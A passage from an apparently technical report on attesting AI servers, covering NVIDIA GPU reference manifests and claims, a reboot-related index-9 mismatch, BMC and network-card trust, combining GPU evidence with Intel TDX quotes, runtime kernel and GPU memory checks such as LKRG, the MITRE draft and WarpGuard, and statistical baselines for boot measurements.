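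The driver also delivers part of the GPU's firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver loads the images for one of the GPU's internal processors into memory, and the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running them. These images usually come with the driver release, so a driver update can change the GPU's measurements, and possibly its attestation key, even if the firmware stored on the card has not changed.

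According to NVIDIA, the report is an SPDM 1.1 measurement response. It contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash. It also has a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.

#### Choosing the manifests

The verifier uses those two version numbers to fetch two reference manifests from NVIDIA's service, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows the format, a signed XML file with SHA-384 hashes. The verifier checks the certificates and signature on each file before using it.

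The verifier chooses the manifest by firmware version, so a routine update needn't cause a mismatch. When the example server's GPUs go from firmware 97.00.E4.00.1E to 97.00.FA.00.09, the verifier fetches the VBIOS manifest for the new version, if NVIDIA has published one. Reporting a false version would do little to help malicious firmware pass, because its hashes would then have to match that version's manifest.

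However, an old release with a known flaw also has a genuine manifest, so a GPU rolled back to that release would match every value. NVIDIA can withdraw a release by revoking a certificate behind its manifest, and its troubleshooting guide tells users to change versions when this happens. Until NVIDIA revokes the certificate, the relying party itself has to reject the old release, for example by requiring a minimum driver and VBIOS version.

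#### Comparing the 64 records

Each entry in a manifest has an index, a flag marking it active or inactive, a number of "alternatives" and a hash. The two manifests divide the indexes between them, and the verifier compares the report's value at each index with the active entry for that index. The values in this example are invented.

| Index | Driver manifest | VBIOS manifest | Report | Result |
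|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inactive | Inactive | 17 | No comparison |
| 1 | 12 | Inactive | 12 | Match |
| 2 | Inactive | 30 or 31 | 31 | Match |
| 3 | Inactive | 45 | 58 | Mismatch |

The mismatch at index 3 makes the whole comparison fail. If both manifests had an active entry at index 3, the verifier would report a conflict instead. NVIDIA advises users in that case to try other versions of the driver or VBIOS and to report the conflict.

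The "30 or 31" at index 2 reflects the "alternatives" field. NVIDIA's guide doesn't explain the field, but its name and the numbering of the hashes from Hash0 suggest that one index can have several accepted values. Gu and colleagues likewise write that the verifier compares each measurement with the "allowed values". Alternatives are different from two separate entries for the same index in one manifest, which NVIDIA's Python software treats as an error.

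Alternatives would let NVIDIA approve a measurement with two legitimate values without asking customers to ignore the measurement. The active flag is cruder because it is part of the signed manifest, so it applies to every GPU that uses that manifest and can't describe the settings of an individual card.

#### From measurements to claims

The verifier reports its findings as claims, which are named fields in the attestation result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 for each GPU in version 3.0, plus a few for the attestation as a whole. Separate claims make it possible to distinguish problems that a single pass or fail result would combine.

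| What the claim covers | A possible reason for failure |
|---|---|
| The random number in the report matches the request | Somebody has replayed an old report, or the software has a fault |
| The firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report | The certificate and the report belong to different firmware |
| The verifier could fetch the manifest | The network is down, or no manifest exists for this version |
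| No index is active in both manifests | The two releases don't work together for attestation |
| The measurements match | Tampering, a developer mode, or an unsupported version |

Other claims give the driver and VBIOS versions, an identifier for the GPU, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. NVIDIA doesn't state how the verifier calculates the overall result from them. A relying party can avoid depending on that calculation by also setting its own requirements for specific claims, for example that the measurements match, the random number is the one it sent, debugging is off and the driver is recent.

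It can also respond differently to different failures. If the verifier couldn't fetch a manifest, the server should stay out of use while the fetch is retried, but a mismatch in the measurements needs an investigation.

Claims from NVIDIA's older remote service, version 1.0, also listed the indexes that failed, with the expected and actual values. The claim lists for versions 2.0 and 3.0 don't include this information. A relying party that receives only the newer claims can tell that a measurement differed, but needs another source, such as the verifier's error messages, to identify which one.

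### Measurements without labels

Even the index number may not help much, because the entries in NVIDIA's sample GPU manifest have names such as Measurement_0 and Measurement_1, which only repeat it. An administrator who sees a mismatch at index 20 can't tell from the manifest whether it concerns executable code, a setting or a fuse. Gu and colleagues could count the records and describe their format, but they give only firmware and configuration as general examples of the contents.

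Without labels for the GPU's measurements, it is hard to write a policy that checks only some of them. An operator can ignore the boot order in a server's boot log and keep checking the boot loader, but ignoring one index on the GPU might exclude a harmless setting or the firmware that protects the GPU's memory. Outsiders also can't calculate the expected hash if they don't know which data went into it, so they have to accept NVIDIA's values as a whole.

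The word "driver" in the manifest's name has also misled users. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that GPU attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of the NVIDIA kernel module, the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel. Someone replied that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly.

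The GPU driver negotiates the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU, so a malicious driver could leak them while the GPU's report remained correct. The main processor's evidence therefore has to cover the driver, for example through a measured disk image or a rule that the kernel loads only signed modules. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends turning on Secure Boot so that the virtual machine loads only GPU drivers signed by the Linux distribution.

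Gu and colleagues ran into a similar lack of documentation when they tested the firewall that hides the GPU's control registers from the host. They read 4,194,304 register addresses with confidential mode on, and 1,042 still returned a value other than zero or an error code. They couldn't tell whether this exposure was dangerous because NVIDIA doesn't publish what each register does, and they asked the company to explain why these registers need to stay readable.

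### A failure that appeared after reboots

A 2026 incident, reported by one user, shows how the missing labels matter in practice. The user rented confidential virtual machines with GPUs from Google Cloud, on a schedule that stopped and started them every day. Attestation passed consistently after a full stop and start, but after a reboot it failed with a mismatch at index 9.

The fault occurred whether the user, an automatic process or host maintenance had caused the reboot. Further reboots didn't clear it, and only another full stop and start did. In one case, logged on 2 March 2026, the machine rebooted automatically and the measurement result changed to a failure at index 9. The user suspected that the fault arose when a machine rebooted without releasing and reacquiring its hardware.

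Google Cloud now lists a mismatch at index 9 as a known issue. It recommends the same full stop and restart, confirms that a reboot from inside the virtual machine doesn't help, and says that it is working on a fix with NVIDIA. It doesn't give a cause or say that reboots trigger the fault.

Possible explanations include something in the GPU surviving a reboot and changing a measurement, or the firmware measuring itself at a different point in its startup. The index number and hash are not enough to tell which is correct. If the second value is legitimate, NVIDIA could perhaps add it to the manifest as an alternative, but someone would first have to show that tampering couldn't produce the same value.

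If a GPU fails attestation, a passing report after the virtual machine restarts doesn't show that the GPU is trustworthy, because the report may describe a different one. When a cloud customer stops a virtual machine, the provider can give its GPU to someone else and assign another at the next start.

For mismatches in general, NVIDIA advises users to check that the GPU is in production mode and that the driver and VBIOS are supported versions. If the mismatch persists, they should stop using the system and find a replacement that passes. An operator could adapt this advice here by saving the failed report, restarting the machine fully, and sending it work only after it passes with a new random number. Exempting index 9 would be easier and keep more machines in service, but the operator wouldn't know what it had stopped checking.

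### Network cards and the BMC

Network card measurements are easier to interpret. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* labels the measurements of the ConnectX-8, the generation after the example server's ConnectX-7 cards, so an administrator can tell a firmware version from a firmware hash or a hash of the manufacturer's settings. If only the settings hash differs after a repair, the operator can reasonably start by checking those settings.

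A network card with tampered firmware can read or alter the traffic passing through it, and may be able to reach the server's memory. Encryption between applications limits the damage. A passing TPM quote is not evidence that the card's firmware is intact.

The BMC is a harder case because it manages the other parts. It can often install firmware, restart devices and change settings while the main processors are off. Gu and colleagues include interference through the BMC among the attacks a confidential GPU should withstand. The GPU's signature checks should stop a BMC from installing firmware that NVIDIA never signed, but they may not stop it from installing an old signed release.

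A BMC's web interface is poor evidence of the BMC's state, because compromised firmware would control what the interface displays. In NVIDIA's switch trays, an external root of trust measures the BMC's firmware and signs the result. On a server whose BMC has no equivalent, the operator may have only a version number that the BMC reports about itself.

Even trustworthy measurements must be compared with the right manifest. NVIDIA (2026) warns that comparing measurements from a switch chip's root of trust with the manifest for the UEFI firmware will always fail. An inventory that confused the two would make an unmodified machine look modified, so the operator has to update the inventory whenever a repair changes which devices are present.

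A BMC can also collect SPDM evidence from other devices and pass it to a remote verifier. The signatures and random numbers stop a compromised BMC from forging a clean report or replaying an old one, but it can still withhold a report or claim that a device is missing.

### One verdict for the whole node

The scheduler needs a single attestation result for the example server, which has eight GPUs, two switch chips, eight ConnectX-7 cards, two BlueField-3 cards and a BMC. The simplest rule is to fail the node if any device fails attestation. This suits AI work because a job usually spreads its data over all eight GPUs, and one compromised GPU could expose or corrupt its share of the data.

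NVIDIA's software produces a separate set of claims for each GPU and an overall result containing a digest of each set. A run can use one random number for all the GPUs, as in Google's command-line example, which takes a single 32-byte value. The shared number shows that every report is new, but not that eight reports come from eight different GPUs.

If GPU 5 has tampered firmware, malicious software on the server could ask GPU 4 for a second report and submit it in place of GPU 5's. Both reports would have valid signatures, correct measurements and the right random number. The verifier can catch this by checking that all the GPU identifiers are different. It also needs to know that the server should have eight GPUs, or the software could leave out GPU 5 and send seven good reports.

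Different identifiers don't show that all the GPUs are in the same server, since one report could come from a clean GPU elsewhere. An inventory of the expected identifiers would solve this, but the operator would have to update it at every repair. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's claims has an optional list of the links between a GPU and the switch chips, which could help a verifier that also has evidence from the switches.

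The any-failure rule makes false alarms add up. If each of the 21 devices had an independent 1% chance of a harmless mismatch, the chance of at least one in the server would be

1 − 0.99^21 ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

At a rate of 0.1% per device, it would be about 2%. Faults such as the one at index 9 are therefore far more disruptive on a server with many devices than on a machine with one GPU. An operator can reduce the disruption by running a second attestation or restarting a device, as long as the node stays out of service until every device passes.

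### GPU evidence inside the processor's quote

Separate processor and GPU reports can let an attacker combine evidence from two machines. Suppose server A has a clean main processor and tampered GPUs, and server B has clean GPUs. The attacker sends A's processor quote and B's GPU reports, all made with the same random number. Each passes, although neither server has both a clean processor and clean GPUs.

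Joining the two kinds of evidence makes this harder. Intel (2026) describes checking a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs in one workflow, with support for the H100 and B200. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Manifold Labs and Intel that goes further by nesting the GPU evidence in the processor's quote. Manifold uses it to check computers it rents from independent owners whom it doesn't trust. Intel TDX runs a virtual machine in a trusted execution environment that the owner's software can't read.

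Manifold calculates the expected TDX measurements when it builds the virtual machine's disk image. While the virtual machine starts, a key service releases the disk's key only if the machine's quote matches those measurements. The virtual machine then attests again about every 72 minutes.

1. A validator, one of the parties that check the network's machines, sends a new random number.
2. Software in the virtual machine collects NVIDIA's attestation report on all attached GPUs, along with details of the server.
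3. The software places this evidence in the user-data field of a TDX quote, which the processor's attestation system signs. The quote also covers the random number.
4. The validator forwards the evidence to Manifold's key service, which sends the quote to Intel Trust Authority and receives a signed answer.
5. The key service checks that answer, compares the TDX measurements with the expected values, and checks the GPU evidence. The server can receive work only if every check passes.

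The user-data field in a TDX quote holds only 64 bytes, far fewer than a GPU report needs. In practice the quote would have to contain a hash of the evidence, with the evidence itself sent alongside it. If the GPU report were changed later, it would no longer match the hash.

In the two-server example, the attacker can no longer attach B's GPU report to A's quote once the quote has been made. The software in A's virtual machine would have to accept B's report before requesting the quote, so the nesting relies on that software to collect evidence only from its own GPUs. The TDX measurements show that the virtual machine started with the expected software, but an attacker who took control of it later might be able to supply another server's report.

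A TPM allows a similar arrangement, because its quote can include a small piece of data from the requester. The server could hash the verifier's random number together with the GPU reports and have the TPM include the result. But without a trusted execution environment, the owner's operating system would collect the reports, and the owner could modify that system to mix evidence from two servers.

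In addition to hashes, Manifold checks the server's IP address. The key service records the address after the first successful attestation, and every later request for that virtual machine must come from the same one. Patidar and colleagues intend this to make copying the encrypted disk to another machine much harder. The check also blocks an honest owner whose internet provider assigns a new address. The virtual machine then becomes permanently inaccessible, and the owner has to request a new one, although no firmware, software or hardware has changed.

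## Checking memory while the machine runs

A quote that a TPM signs a month after boot still contains month-old boot measurements. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running kernel on day 10, every later quote still matches the reference values. Spina and colleagues call this the attestation gap and say it can hide threats such as unauthorised code, data theft and rootkits, which are malicious programs that conceal themselves inside the kernel.

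Measuring memory again while the server runs narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) points out that measurement can only detect corruption, not prevent it, and that an attacker can always act between a check and the decision based on it. Memory also changes constantly on a healthy server, so a checker has to know which parts should stay the same.

### What can be hashed

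| Region of main memory | Known-good value | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code and read-only data | Yes, after adjusting for the load address and the kernel's own patches | Hash the region |
| System call and interrupt tables | Yes, after the same address adjustment | Hash the table, or check where each entry points |
| Loaded kernel modules | Yes for each module's code, though the set of modules varies | Compare the list with an approved one, and hash the code |
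| Program files | Yes, from the publisher | Hash each file before use |
| Process lists and similar kernel records | No | Compare the records with each other |
| Page tables | No | Check that kernel addresses still lead to the measured code |
| Heaps, stacks, network queues, training data | No | Few general checks exist |

A heap is memory that a program requests as it runs, and a stack holds the temporary values of the functions in progress. Page tables translate the addresses that programs use into locations in physical memory. The contents of all three depend on what the server is doing at that moment. A training dataset can have a known hash on disk, but the batch in memory changes with every training step.

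### How a random load address changes the hash

Linux usually loads its kernel at a random address on each boot, so that an attacker can't predict where a function will be. Most of the code doesn't depend on the address, but some instructions and tables contain full addresses, which the startup code has to adjust in a step called relocation.

The toy hash from the earlier sections, new P = (3 × P + m) mod 100, shows the effect. Suppose a piece of kernel code consists of three numbers: the instruction 12, the address of a function 5 places after the start of the kernel, and the instruction 7. The kernel loads at address 20 on the first boot and at 60 on the second.

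| | Code in memory | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| First boot (load address 20) | 12, 25, 7 | 12, then 61, then 90 |
| Second boot (load address 60) | 12, 65, 7 | 12, then 1, then 10 |
| Either boot, load address subtracted | 12, 5, 7 | 12, then 41, then 30 |

The code is the same on both boots, but its hash is 90 on one and 10 on the other. Normalising, which means subtracting the load address from each relocated number before hashing, gives a hash of 30 on both boots. The operator can calculate that hash in advance from the kernel file on disk.

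Normalising still exposes tampering. Suppose an attacker replaces the address 65 with 88, the address of the attacker's own code, on the second boot. The normalised number is then 88 − 60 = 28 instead of 5, and the hash becomes 99. The attacker could try to make the checker use a false load address of 83, since 88 − 83 = 5. That would work in this example, which has only one address, but a real kernel has many, and subtracting 83 would make all the others wrong.

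Linux also patches its own code while it runs. For an optional feature such as tracing, the kernel can rewrite an instruction so that the processor either skips the feature or jumps to it, a mechanism called a jump label. Suppose the third number in the example is 7 with the feature off and 9 with it on. A checker can accept either value at that position and replace it with 7 before hashing. Any other value stays in place and changes the hash. Without this step, a kernel with 20 independent jump labels would have 2^20 = 1,048,576 legitimate hashes.

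The checker therefore needs an accurate description of every patch the kernel may make, and that description changes between kernel releases. Linux Kernel Runtime Guard (LKRG), an open-source module that checks the running kernel, has needed repeated updates as a result. Its publisher, Openwall (2018), listed support for jump labels in module code as a major change in version 0.5. By version 0.8, the developers had also adapted LKRG to changes in the jump label mechanism in kernels 5.3, 5.5 and 5.6 (Solar Designer, 2020).

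### Tables that direct the kernel

A program asks the kernel for a service, such as opening a file, through a system call. The kernel keeps the address of each service routine in the system call table. The interrupt descriptor table similarly holds the addresses the processor jumps to when a device sends an interrupt or an error occurs. Both tables attract attackers because changing one address can redirect a service that every program uses.

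*Kernel-level Rootkit Detection, Prevention and Behavior Profiling* (Nadim, Lee and Akopian, 2023) describes three ways to hijack a system call, each of which requires a different check. An attacker can change an address in the system call table, which alters the table's hash. The attacker can also overwrite the first instructions of the service routine, which leaves the table intact but alters the hash of the kernel code. Finally, the attacker can build a second table and make the kernel use it. The original table and code then remain unchanged, so the checker must also confirm which table the kernel is using.

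A memory checker also has to follow the address translation that the processor uses. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a page of kernel code, modify the copy, and change the page tables so that the processor runs the copy. The checker would read the original physical page and find nothing wrong.

### Files recorded by the Integrity Measurement Architecture

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues measurement after boot. It hashes a program file before the kernel runs it, adds the hash to a log and extends PCR 10. According to Rowe, its inventors saw that many security failures start outside the low-level components that boot measurements cover.

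Because an extension is permanent until restart, IMA can expose an attack that has already finished. If an intruder runs a malicious program for five seconds and then deletes it, the program's hash stays in the log. But an intruder who takes over the kernel can stop new measurements from reaching the TPM.

Updates are also complicated by the log keeping every entry until the server restarts. Suppose an operator replaces version 1 of a library with version 2 on a running server. The log then contains the hashes of both versions. If the operator later withdraws approval for version 1 because of a flaw, the server fails attestation until it restarts, even if no program still uses the old library. If the verifier instead accepts the old entry, it can't determine from the log whether a long-running program still has version 1 in memory.

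IMA measures files, so it doesn't detect when an attacker alters a program already in memory. It also doesn't always measure the code that matters. An AI server typically runs Python programs, and for these the compiled file is the Python interpreter, which is the same whatever script it runs. Spina and colleagues warn that IMA may miss scripts that a program loads dynamically and code that it generates as it runs. An operator can configure IMA to measure more files, but this makes the log longer and adds reference values to maintain.

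### Rules for memory that keeps changing

A checker can test whether a process list satisfies an invariant, a statement that should be true of every healthy kernel at any time. It can't compare the list with a known-good hash, because the list changes whenever a program starts or stops.

Linux keeps a list of all processes, which administrators' tools use to show what is running. The scheduler also keeps run queues of the processes that are ready to run. A rootkit can remove a malicious process from the list, but the process still has to enter a run queue to do any work. That gives the invariant that every process in a run queue is also in the process list.

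Process list: 101, 102, 103
Run queue: 101, 103, 207

Process 207 breaks the rule, but process 102 doesn't, because a process waiting for a disk or network reply can be in the list without being ready to run. The rule doesn't use a reference value, so it needs no change when the operator installs new software. But it detects only hidden processes, so it misses a malicious process that stays in both places and malicious code inside an existing process.

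The checker also has to read the two records at nearly the same time. If a process starts after the checker copies the list but before it reads the run queue, a healthy server appears to break the rule. Repeating the test before raising an alarm removes most such errors.

Another invariant applies to function pointers, the addresses that the kernel stores in its data and later jumps to. Nobody can list their correct values in advance, but each should point into the code of the kernel or an approved module. An attacker can satisfy this rule by redirecting a pointer to a genuine function that helps the attack when called in the wrong place, so some checkers also test whether the function is of the right type.

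### Monitors outside the operating system

An attacker who controls the kernel can tamper with a checker that runs inside it, so researchers moved the checker onto separate hardware. According to Nadim and colleagues, one of the first such systems, Copilot, was an add-in card that read the server's memory without help from the kernel. It recorded hashes of the kernel's code, module code and important data structures, then periodically recalculated them. Nick Petroni and colleagues extended the idea to invariants in changing data. Gibraltar inferred invariants automatically, so it belongs with statistical baselines.

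Periodic checks miss an attack that undoes its changes between them. Suppose a card checks once every 60 seconds and an attack lasts 10 seconds. If the attack starts at a random moment, the chance that a check falls within it is 10 ÷ 60, about 17%. Ten independent attacks would have an 84% chance of at least one detection (1 − (5/6)^10), but an attacker who knew the schedule could avoid every check. Vigilare addressed this by watching memory traffic for writes to regions that should never change, and KI-Mon extended the approach to some kernel objects that do change. Nadim and colleagues list the extra hardware needed for this monitoring as a drawback.

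#### What is in use now

Cloud providers can run the monitor beneath the customer's virtual machine. Google Cloud's *VM Threat Detection overview* describes a service that includes a rootkit detector and uses no processor time inside the customer's machine. Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion* lists what the detector can report, including changes to read-only kernel data, unexpected modules, unexpected handlers for system calls and interrupts, and unexpected processes in the run queue. Rust Digger's *kernel rootkit.proto*, a copy of Google's definition file, defines these processes as ones in the run queue but not in the process list, which violates the invariant described above.

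A DGX B200 that runs Linux directly has no such layer beneath it, but its BlueField-3 cards can do a similar job. App Shield, described in NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation*, reads the server's main memory from the card. It needs no monitoring software on the server, only files that the operator generates there beforehand.

1. The operator runs a tool on the server that records hashes of a chosen process's memory.
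2. The operator copies the resulting files to the BlueField card.
3. At regular intervals, the card hashes the pages of that process currently in memory and compares them with the originals.
4. For each program file or library, the card reports how many pages it checked and how many were valid.

According to an older version of NVIDIA's guide, App Shield hashes only pages that the process can't write to, so it doesn't check the process's heap or stack. Any tampering before step 1 becomes part of the reference, as with trust on first use.

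LKRG instead runs inside the kernel. It checks kernel and module code, including its own, along with processor flags and the kernel's records of running processes (Solar Designer, 2025, *Linux Kernel Runtime Guard (LKRG) 1.0*). Its developers declared it mature in September 2025, more than seven years after its first release. *LKRG 1.0.1* (Solar Designer, 2026) reports tests on kernels up to Linux 7.0. An attacker with full control of the kernel could in principle disable LKRG, but would have to do so before LKRG detects the intrusion.

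Trusted execution environments make outside monitoring harder, because a BlueField card or a cloud provider's scanner can't inspect the kernel running inside them. The checker has to run inside the environment, where a compromised kernel may be able to tamper with it.

#### The order of the checks

Rowe shows that the order in which a system takes its measurements affects what they prove. In his example, one tool checks the kernel, and a virus scanner, which relies on the kernel to read files, checks the rest of the machine. If the scanner runs first, an attacker who has already corrupted the kernel can hide the malicious files during the scan, restore the kernel, and then pass the kernel check. If the kernel check runs first, the attacker must instead corrupt the kernel or the scanner in the short interval between the checks, or corrupt something deeper, such as the tool that checks the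 kernel.

Rowe proves a general version of this result, which he calls "recent or deep". The result assumes that measurements accurately reflect the state of what they cover, so it doesn't protect against a checker that reads the wrong table. For the example server, it suggests that a verifier should obtain evidence about the BlueField card's firmware before relying on the card's report about the server's memory.

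### MITRE's kernel layer

The MITRE draft turns checks like these into attestation evidence. Spina and colleagues place the software that collects and judges the evidence inside the trusted execution environment, or next to it, and send only a signed verdict outside. They do this partly because a full kernel check may read gigabytes of memory, and partly because the raw data would reveal the kernel's memory layout and the programs running on the machine. The draft specifies four items for the kernel.

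| Evidence | Compared with | Intended to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the system call table | The value at boot | Changed system call addresses |
| Hash of the interrupt descriptor table | A known-good value | Changed interrupt handlers |
| List of loaded modules | An approved list | Unauthorised modules |
| Kernel memory invariants | Rules about memory layout and pointers | Hidden processes, memory corruption and advanced rootkits |

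Using the system call table's value at boot as the reference avoids normalising addresses, because the load address doesn't change until the next restart. But if an attacker alters the table before the software records its value, the altered value becomes the reference. Normalising addresses would let the verifier use a value calculated from the kernel file instead.

The first three items don't cover the kernel's code. An attacker who overwrites the start of a system call routine leaves both tables and the module list unchanged, so detection would depend on the invariant checks. The draft describes these checks only in general terms and says they need a specialised service. It lets implementers choose simpler methods, as long as they disclose what those methods miss.

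#### Hooks that leave the tables unchanged

Spina and colleagues also identify a gap in their list. Linux has built-in facilities, including kprobes, ftrace and tracepoints, that let a privileged user attach code to kernel functions. Administrators use them to diagnose faults and monitor performance, but an attacker can use them to intercept a function without changing the system call table, the interrupt table or the list of modules.

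Hashing the kernel's code would catch some of these hooks, because kprobes and ftrace usually work by patching instructions. But a normaliser might undo the patch that reveals the attack. Tracepoints are especially hard to catch this way because Linux typically switches them on through jump labels, which a normaliser has to accept. The draft instead recommends listing the active kprobe and ftrace hooks and comparing them with the expected ones. The expected list has to include hooks from the operator's monitoring tools, so installing a new tool can cause a mismatch on an unmodified kernel.

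Google's detector covers part of this gap by checking an invariant. According to Rust Digger's copy of the definition file, it reports kprobes whose code lies outside the expected kernel and module regions. The check needs no list of permitted hooks, but it would not report a hook that runs code from an approved module.

#### The 60-second interval

The draft recommends collecting this evidence every 60 seconds, a default that operators can change. Manifold's virtual machines attest far less often, about every 72 minutes. If the software stops reporting for twice the collection interval, the verifier treats the machine as failed, so an attacker can't avoid detection simply by silencing the software. Operators should also be able to request an immediate check, for example after a warning about a new attack.

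With a 60-second interval, a lasting change to one of the checked regions goes unnoticed for up to a minute, or 30 seconds on average. An intruder could steal a model in that time. At full speed, one of the example server's network cards sends 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, enough to copy a 100-gigabyte weight file to another server in 2 seconds. Checking more often takes more processing time and would still be too slow to prevent this. Frequent checks are more useful against an intruder who needs to remain on the machine.

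When a kernel check fails, the draft calls for immediately ceasing to trust the virtual machine and recommends replacing it instead of repairing it. The replacement must pass a complete attestation before it receives any keys. False alarms are therefore disruptive, particularly if one interrupts a long training job.

### Accelerator memory

The GPUs' memory also holds both fixed and changing data. These include weights, the numbers a model has learned; activations, the intermediate results it calculates for a particular input; and optimiser state, the running statistics that the training software uses to adjust the weights.

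| Contents of GPU memory | Serving a finished model | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| GPU programs | Fixed, unless the software compiles new ones | The same |
| Weights | Fixed | Change at each update |
| Activations | Change with each input | Change with each batch |
| Optimiser state | Absent | Changes at each update |

Only the first two rows have stable values to compare, and the weights are stable only while the server isn't training them. During training, an operator can hash a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights and optimiser state) and check the hash again before resuming. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the software saved it, but not that the calculations before that point were correct.

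For finished models, Spina and colleagues recommend checking the weights as the server decrypts them, because weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes and hashing them separately at boot would take too long. Authenticated encryption adds a short tag to the encrypted data, and decryption fails if anyone without the key has changed the file. Someone with the key can still encrypt different weights with a valid tag, so the framework also calls for recording a digest as evidence and for a signature from the model's publisher.

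A hash taken when the weights load can't detect changes an attacker later makes to them in GPU memory. Repeating the hash is possible but slow. At an assumed 2 gigabytes per second, hashing 100 gigabytes would take 50 seconds, so a check run every minute would take up most of that minute. The file's hash also may not match the contents of memory, because the software can split the weights over eight GPUs and convert them to another number format. The operator would need a reference hash for each GPU's share in the format that GPU uses.

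The MITRE draft has no standard evidence for what a GPU does with its memory. It lists GPU telemetry and attestation of training across several servers as future work. It also excludes attacks that change only data on a program's heap or stack, which its kernel and behaviour checks wouldn't detect.

### WarpGuard

Programs running on a GPU can be attacked. NVIDIA GPUs don't mark memory as non-executable, so they can run code from memory that programs can write to. A GPU program that writes past the end of a buffer can also overwrite a function's return address. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, July 2026) presents a system for attesting what GPU programs do after they start. Most of the team works at NVIDIA.

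WarpGuard checks control flow, the order in which a program runs its parts. Before deployment, the operator uses a clean copy of the software to build a map of the permitted jumps within each program. For each place in the CPU program that starts a GPU program, the operator also writes a policy listing the permitted GPU programs and launch settings.

1. When the main processor launches a GPU program, WarpGuard hashes the program's instructions and records the launch settings and the place in the code that requested the launch.
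2. Extra instructions inside the GPU program record which parts run.
3. WarpGuard sends these records to a verifier, which checks the launch against the policy and each jump against the map.

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording every thread would produce too much data. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. The active threads in a warp execute the same instruction, so WarpGuard records one entry for the whole warp. If the threads take different branches, it records each branch separately.

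The launch records matter because an attacker can use a genuine GPU program in the wrong place. In the team's example, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with a legitimate model that usually reports no obstacle. The substitute has an approved hash and follows only permitted paths, but the policy for that launch doesn't allow it. Changing the number of threads can also alter a calculation without altering the code, so the policy includes the launch settings.

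Lindenmeier and colleagues tested the path check by reproducing a known attack on a GPU program with two functions, sum1 and sum2. An overflow in sum1 changed its return address, so the GPU continued into sum2. Both functions belonged to the program, so checking which code had run did not reveal the attack. The verifier detected it because the map had no jump from the end of sum1 to sum2.

The prototype doesn't implement the whole design. It collects records of the main processor's control flow but doesn't verify them, and a person has to compare the launches with the policy. The paper analyzes altered programs, substituted programs and changed launch settings, but demonstrates only the overflow attack. The launch hash is also weaker than the design requires because it uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit function that isn't meant to resist deliberate collisions. An attacker could probably craft a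 modified program with an approved hash. The paper says the hash covers the position and operation code of each instruction, but later says it covers every instruction byte. If the first description is correct, changing a constant in an instruction might not change the hash.

The tests ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and similar devices. Recording every block of code made eight AI models between 15.5 and 120 times slower. Recording only function entries reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times, but it misses diversions within a function. The team considers this option acceptable for some embedded uses. On a rented AI server, even a 1.9-fold slowdown would nearly halve the output. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording instructions, and the team suggests that future GPUs could record control flow in hardware.

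WarpGuard doesn't yet cover GPU programs compiled at run time, which frameworks such as PyTorch can do, or code that an attacker injects into writable GPU memory. It also trusts the operating system and the GPU driver, and stores its records in GPU memory, where a compromised program might overwrite them before they reach the verifier. Nor does it cover attacks that change only data on the GPU. If an attacker replaced a model's weights in GPU memory, the same programs would normally follow the same permitted paths, and the verifier would accept the run.

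## Statistical baselines built from many boots and many machines

Approved lists, rules over boot logs and memory checks all require someone to specify in advance what a healthy server looks like. The vendor can do this for BIOS code, but often nobody can for a boot order that shifts or a GPU program whose running time varies. In those cases, an operator can record what its servers normally do and use that record as a statistical baseline for finding exceptions.

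A baseline can count how often each hash value or log entry occurs. It can also use numeric measurements, such as how long a calculation takes or how many instructions a program runs. Averaging hashes or measuring the distance between them is meaningless, because the difference between two hashes doesn't show how much the underlying data changed.

### Counting changes in the boot history

NVIDIA considers measured boot in NICo most suitable for stable environments, because frequent changes require frequent approvals. It advises studying past reports before choosing PCRs but doesn't give a method. A simple method is to count, for each log entry, how often the value differed from the previous boot and how often it was new for that server.

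| Log entry | Changes since the previous boot | Values not seen before | New values that match a recorded update |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS code | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Boot order | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Live processor clock speed | 299 | 299 | 0 |
| Driver image on a network card | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The boot order changes often but only among three values, so the operator could approve all three. The clock speed is new every time, so no list of values will cover it. The driver image has changed only once, less than any other entry in the table, but the operator should investigate that change first because no update explains it. An operator who looked only at how often each entry changed would miss this.

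### What 300 quiet boots establish

Suppose an entry has shown no new value in n boots, and let p be the chance that any one boot produces a new value. If the boots are independent, the chance of seeing no new value in n boots is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%.

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an entry has not changed in n boots, the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of changing in any one boot is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 boots, the bound is 0.99%, so a fleet of 1,000 servers that each restart once a week could still produce about ten harmless mismatches a week from that entry. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 boots without a change.

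A server that restarts once a week takes nearly six years to reach 300 boots, but 100 identical servers together reach that total in three weeks. The operator can pool firmware code values across servers, and for settings that differ between machines, it can pool records of whether each machine's value changed.

For an entry that has already shown several values, the Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next boot will bring a new one. The chance is roughly the share of past boots whose value has occurred exactly once. If 6 of 300 boots had such a value, the estimate is 6 ÷ 300 = 2%.

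#### When boots are not independent

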